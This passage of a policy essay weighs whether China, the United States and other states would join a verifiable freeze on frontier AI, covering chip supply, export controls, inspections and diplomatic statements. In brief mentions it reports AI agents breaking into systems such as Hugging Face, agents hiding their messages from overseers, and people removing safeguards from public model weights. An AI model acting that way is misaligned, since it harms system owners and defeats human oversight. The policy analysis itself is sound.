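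The chip makers, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could make a freeze work or supply the people defying it. Taiwan is the most awkward case, because China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under an arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency, and they suggest doing the same for chips. For now, much of the cooperation on supply is directed against China. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks from China-related risks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

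The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, cheap energy and plans for enormous data centres. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Both Gulf states depend on American chips, so the US government could refuse to sell them more, but it would have much less control over chips already delivered. If the two states stayed outside a freeze, a company that wanted to keep training could rent computers there, much as shipowners register in Liberia for its looser rules.

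**Russia.** Western sanctions have restricted Russia's access to advanced chips since 2022, and its models are well behind the leading ones. It has good reason to join a freeze, because it would lose little and the countries ahead of it would be held back. But if it refused, members couldn't safely bomb it because it has nuclear weapons, and it could veto any action by the UN Security Council. An embargo would work only if China enforced it too.

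Any of these states could start from a model whose weights are public, remove its safeguards and train it further. MIRI's cap on further training would bind only members. A freeze would at least stop members from publishing better models, so outsiders would start from a known point and could no longer copy new advances from the leaders.

That loss could slow an outsider considerably. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's advances. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The follower would never overtake the leader, even if the leader cut the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable from the usual 50% to 0.86%.

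These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that members facing an outsider might be safer developing AI very slowly than stopping. This supports Amodei's plan more than MIRI's, unless MIRI is right that slowing down only postpones the disaster.

If the first country to finish makes the world safe for both, the chance of catastrophe in the same model is 80% when both countries race. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. Under that assumption, a pause would be well worth having even if a rival refused to join. If each country's project instead stays dangerous until it finishes, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

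### Paris, Bridgetown and New York

President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed.

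*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Russia are also missing from the list of signatories. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip supply, did join.

The signatories promised to develop common ways to evaluate frontier models and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they did not agree to pause. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. On published weights, the declaration only acknowledges the risk that people will remove safeguards and says that open development has benefits. The text on the Canadian site called for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*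 (2026) added verification to that list.

The declaration does nothing to states that stay out, so they lose little by not signing, and states that join give up little. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence about who would accept a freeze. However, neither of the two countries most important to an AI treaty was willing to sign even this declaration.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in September that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures,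 testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council in New York that countries also needed common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A one-year deadline is short but not absurd. Diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, though they were building on a 1985 convention and a few companies made most of the chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. The starting points Guterres suggested are much closer to the Paris declaration than to a ban on training, so governments could meet his deadline without slowing AI at all.

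Participants at the Bridgetown summit also proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries could have a basic level of computing power. They meant this as development aid and did not ask for restraint in return. A freeze treaty could offer the same chips, under inspection, to states that joined, much as the Montreal fund paid for the switch away from CFCs. That might win over dozens of countries that have no frontier laboratory to give up, but it would mean little to a government that already has one.

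## Whether China would join

China's government has neither accepted nor rejected a pause on frontier AI. Its officials say that AI must stay under human control and that countries should discuss how to ensure this at the United Nations. They object to American chip controls, and they have not said publicly what they would want in return for slowing down.

### What Chinese officials have said

The foreign ministry's best-known comment came on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He had been asked about Amodei's essay, which described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. The essay also asked the US government to stop selling China powerful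 chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Guo's reply is good evidence that China dislikes Amodei's terms, but little evidence of whether it would accept a pause on other terms.

On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would agree to a verifiable global pause. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, said that China had noted the remarks. According to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), she added that governments should carefully judge how much to regulate and promptly improve their measures against loss of control. She said China supported detailed talks on AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums. Mao avoided the question, but she did not reject the idea, though she could easily have done so.

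China's proposals for global AI governance do not include a pause. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. Both would give developing countries a larger say and China more influence over the rules. MIRI's draft, in which the United States and China run the executive council, is hard to reconcile with the initiative's language on equal rights and exclusive blocs, although Chinese officials might like having a veto more than they would say publicly.

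China shows more concern about dangerous AI in its domestic rules than in its diplomacy. Developers have had to register certain algorithms since 2022. In the week after Guo's remark, China published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and recursive self-improvement. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner as saying that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common "than people might assume". The first two editions were guidance rather than law, so the framework is weak evidence that China would stop any AI development. But China would have little reason to warn its own developers about loss of control if it raised the issue only to impress foreigners.

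### Companies, scientists and policy institutes

Chinese AI companies want to build more capable models, much as American ones do. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments but did not promise to stop training.

The companies' wishes may matter less than they would in the United States. In 2021 the Chinese government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a very large industry. It also stopped approving new video games for about nine months in 2018 and again in 2021. If China's leaders decided to join a pause, they could probably make the companies obey.

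Some leading Chinese scientists have endorsed limits that go further than their government's. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Xue Lan, who has led a government advisory committee on AI governance, also signed. The Chinese signatories have access to officials but do not decide policy.

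Policy institutes mostly recommend cooperation on narrower dangers. A commentary from Tsinghua University suggests starting with misuse by criminals and other non-state groups, especially in hacking and biology. Another Tsinghua text warns that one country could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack by the other. An expert quoted by China Daily called limited cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. These measures would leave both countries free to train stronger models.

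The most detailed Chinese reply to a pause proposal is Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues at the university's AI governance centre. They wrote it in June about Favaro and Clark's paper, and they doubt both Anthropic's motives and the idea itself:

- Anthropic published its call three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. A reputation for safety could raise the price, and so could the paper's figures on how much research its AI was doing.
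- Inspectors can see missile silos, but a company can train AI secretly in a private data centre.
- Models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also develop AI, so no agreement could cover everyone.
- Anthropic works closely with American security agencies. It reportedly sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help with work that included offensive cyber operations.

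The timing of the share sale is suggestive, but it does not make the paper wrong. The point about start-ups is weak, because few of them can afford a frontier training run and inspectors could probably find a large run. Yao Xu and colleagues make a stronger point about the American security agencies. A Chinese official has good reason to be wary when a company that helps those agencies with hacking asks China to stop building AI.

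The commentary concludes that no state is inclined to restrict its capabilities voluntarily. It does not discuss what China should do if the United States offered to stop too.

### Seven months behind

A freeze could lock in an American lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap of 4 to 14 months. That is close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped alone.

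The level of the limit matters as much to countries as to companies. China has reason to refuse a ceiling as low as MIRI's, which would keep it behind the United States. A limit at today's frontier would let China catch up, so the United States has reason to refuse that.

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% as much in 2027. ASML is not allowed to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of one, but that people close to the project did not expect it to make working chips before about 2030.

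Chinese companies have made up for some of this by training efficiently and, according to the US government, by distillation. To distil a model, a developer sends it a huge number of prompts, collects the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. This can transfer much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It said many AI companies use distillation and the United States wanted a monopoly, as ABC News reported.

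People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In November an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a pause by the United States alone would be less risky than it looks, because Chinese companies would soon run out of better models to copy. China would also be less likely to win a race, since a company cannot overtake its rival by copying alone.

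### Other reasons to refuse

China's leaders treat AI as a matter of national independence. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. The current Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of the country's main development strategies, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent, according to The News International.

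The economic part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because China's government mostly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and they could do that with existing models. A 2025 government plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, which does not obviously require better models than today's. A freeze on chip production would be more of a problem, because China still has too few chips to run AI everywhere it wants to.

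Chinese officials also see the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The controls have kept changing, which makes American promises harder to trust. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By the time he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, his administration had imposed new curbs on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

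Restrictions on models have been just as abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, as Fudan University recounts. If a treaty offered China access to American AI as a reward for joining, negotiators would have to explain why that access could not be cut off in the same way.

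China would find inspections hard to accept. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in chips made for the Chinese market. Verification experts also want chips to report their location. But China objected to a system that only Americans would control, and it has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It might accept sensors that its own engineers had helped design.

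### Reasons to join

China's most direct reason to join a pause is that a superintelligence nobody could control would threaten it as much as anyone. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Both stopped short of MIRI's position, though neither dismissed the danger as a hoax.

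The Communist Party also has more to lose than most governments from an AI that does not obey. The Party does not tolerate rival centres of power, and its rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If officials worry about what a chatbot might say, they should worry more about thousands of agents that can break into computers and hide their messages. But they might respond by putting AI development under closer state control rather than stopping it. AI also helps the Party watch its citizens, which gives it a reason to want better models.

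A pause becomes more attractive to China if it expects to fall further behind. Suppose all the leading American models began to improve twice as fast, as METR thinks Anthropic's have, while Chinese models started seven months behind and continued at the old speed. Over the next year the Americans would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed and the Chinese 12, so the gap would grow from 7 months' worth of progress to 19.

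That is a simplified case, because Chinese companies also use AI in their research and learn from American advances. Still, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers. A joint freeze would make America's extra chips much less useful, and China would give up a race it might be losing. But Chinese leaders would need to believe they were losing, and a seven-month gap is small enough for them to hope they are not.

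China's record in arms control suggests that it accepts limits once they no longer hold it back. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. It finished a series of nuclear tests in July 1996, the last it has announced, and signed the test ban treaty two months later. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban treaty. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020, which China denied.

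By contrast, China has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal with the United States and Russia, on the grounds that theirs are far larger. China had around 600 warheads in 2024, against about 3,700 in the American stockpile, and was building more. An AI freeze that left countries at unequal levels would resemble those limits much more than the test ban.

Chinese companies have broken an international environmental rule that their government had accepted. After 2012, atmospheric stations in South Korea and Japan detected rising emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that the Montreal Protocol had banned. In 2019 scientists traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. It acted once foreigners had proof, which is encouraging for verifying an AI pause, but atmospheric stations in neighbouring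 countries cannot detect training runs.

### The Washington summit and the hotline

Trump and Xi have already agreed to talk about AI risks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold the next round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

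The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", but they otherwise describe it in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The American name therefore does not mean that diplomats are negotiating over superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

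ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told ABC that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the US-China relationship more stable.

A hotline could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese hospitals, a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that nobody had ordered it. But the American government would have to know about the break-in first, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

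An unrelated dispute could also end the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in earlier talks China seemed to treat AI partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate change, while the American team focused on security and technology. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. A pause that depended on good relations would be at risk whenever the two countries argued about Taiwan.

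Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen in November. It extends a narrower one from 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is progress, but neither agreement limits how capable the AI can be. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

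### Would the United States accept the same terms?

On current evidence, the United States is less willing than China even to discuss international AI rules, though people who ask whether China would join a pause often assume that the United States would. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

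As long as Trump rejects global rules, Xi can call for a framework at the UN without having to open China's data centres to inspectors. Only a serious American offer would test whether he means it.

The terms that the United States would want from China look much less attractive when applied to the United States:

| Term of a joint pause | Why China might refuse | Why the United States might refuse |
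|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | They could learn military and commercial secrets | Chinese inspectors could do the same at OpenAI or Google |
| No exemption for military AI | The army would have to disclose its projects | Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks |
| A limit below today's models | China stays about seven months behind | Companies can no longer use most of their new chips for training |
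| A limit at today's frontier | Little reason, if inspections are fair | China catches up |
| Each country can veto a higher limit | The United States could keep China behind | China could stop American companies indefinitely |

A treaty would also need 67 votes in the US Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. If China refused inspections to protect its commercial secrets, it would be repeating an argument the United States made in the biological weapons talks.

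The United States could agree without a treaty, as it did on the hotline, but a later president could then abandon the deal more easily. Xi would have to consider who might win the 2028 election before he gave up anything that would take years to rebuild. American negotiators have a similar worry about China, where no court or opposition party could make Xi keep his word.

### What Amodei expects instead

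Amodei gives a global pause low odds, partly because he doubts one would last, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He expects a looser arrangement in which export controls hold China back and the Chinese government puts some limits on its own developers. American companies could then use some or all of their lead to slow down.

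This has the great advantage of not needing China's signature. It also fits some of what China is doing, since the new safety framework covers recursive self-improvement and officials can stop a company at any time. But China would choose its own limits and could drop them without telling anyone. The limits would probably be strictest for AI that threatened the Party and loosest for AI that the army wanted.

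The controls have limited China's access to advanced chips more than they have slowed its models. The United States first restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese models have since stayed within 14 months of the American frontier. The controls may still have been worthwhile, because the gap might have closed completely without them. But a lead of seven months would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

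An important objection to controls is that they make an agreement less likely. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The history of arms control counts against the strongest version of Lee's objection. Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the superpowers still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. It would have less to offer if China could already buy every chip it wanted.

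But export controls could make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can follow new chips fairly easily while nearly all of them come from TSMC. The longer China is cut off, the more it will invest in its own factories, where foreign inspectors have no access. Smuggling also makes verification harder, because owners of smuggled chips will not register them if that means losing them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

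The United States could deal with both problems by offering to sell China chips for declared data centres and to grant an amnesty to owners who registered smuggled chips. China would get more computing power to run AI in its economy, and inspectors could check that nobody used it for forbidden training. Amodei would object that China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The United States could reduce that risk by delivering the chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection.

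### What would count as evidence

Chinese leaders' speeches about human control of AI are weak evidence that China would join a pause, because they would make them whether or not they intended to join. An action is much better evidence if a government planning to refuse would be unlikely to take it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that China would join on reasonable terms at 10%. Suppose also that Xi is 95% likely to give another speech about human control if China would join, and 90% likely if it would not. Hearing the speech should raise the estimate only to about 10.5%. Now suppose China is 60% likely to invite American inspectors to a trial at a working data centre if it would join, and 5% likely if it would not. An invitation should raise the estimate from 10% to about 57%.

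| What China might do | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Host a trial inspection on equal terms | Strong evidence that it would consider a freeze |
| Use the hotline to report a serious failure by its own AI | Fairly strong evidence that it wants to cooperate, because the admission would be embarrassing |
| Require developers to get approval before AI may improve itself | Good evidence that it fears losing control, though not that it would accept inspectors |
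| Say what relief from chip controls it would want in return for a limit | Moderate evidence that it is willing to bargain |
| Stop publishing the weights of its best models | Little either way, since it could be caution or secrecy |
| Refuse a trial inspection even with relief from chip controls on offer | Strong evidence against |
| Move its leading developers into secret military projects | Strong evidence against, and a reason to doubt any later promise |

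So far China has taken only the easier steps, agreeing to a dialogue and a hotline and including recursive self-improvement in its guidance. As far as is publicly known, it has taken none of the steps that would count strongly against its joining a freeze. The United States has never offered it a joint freeze with equal inspections, so China has not had to accept or refuse one.
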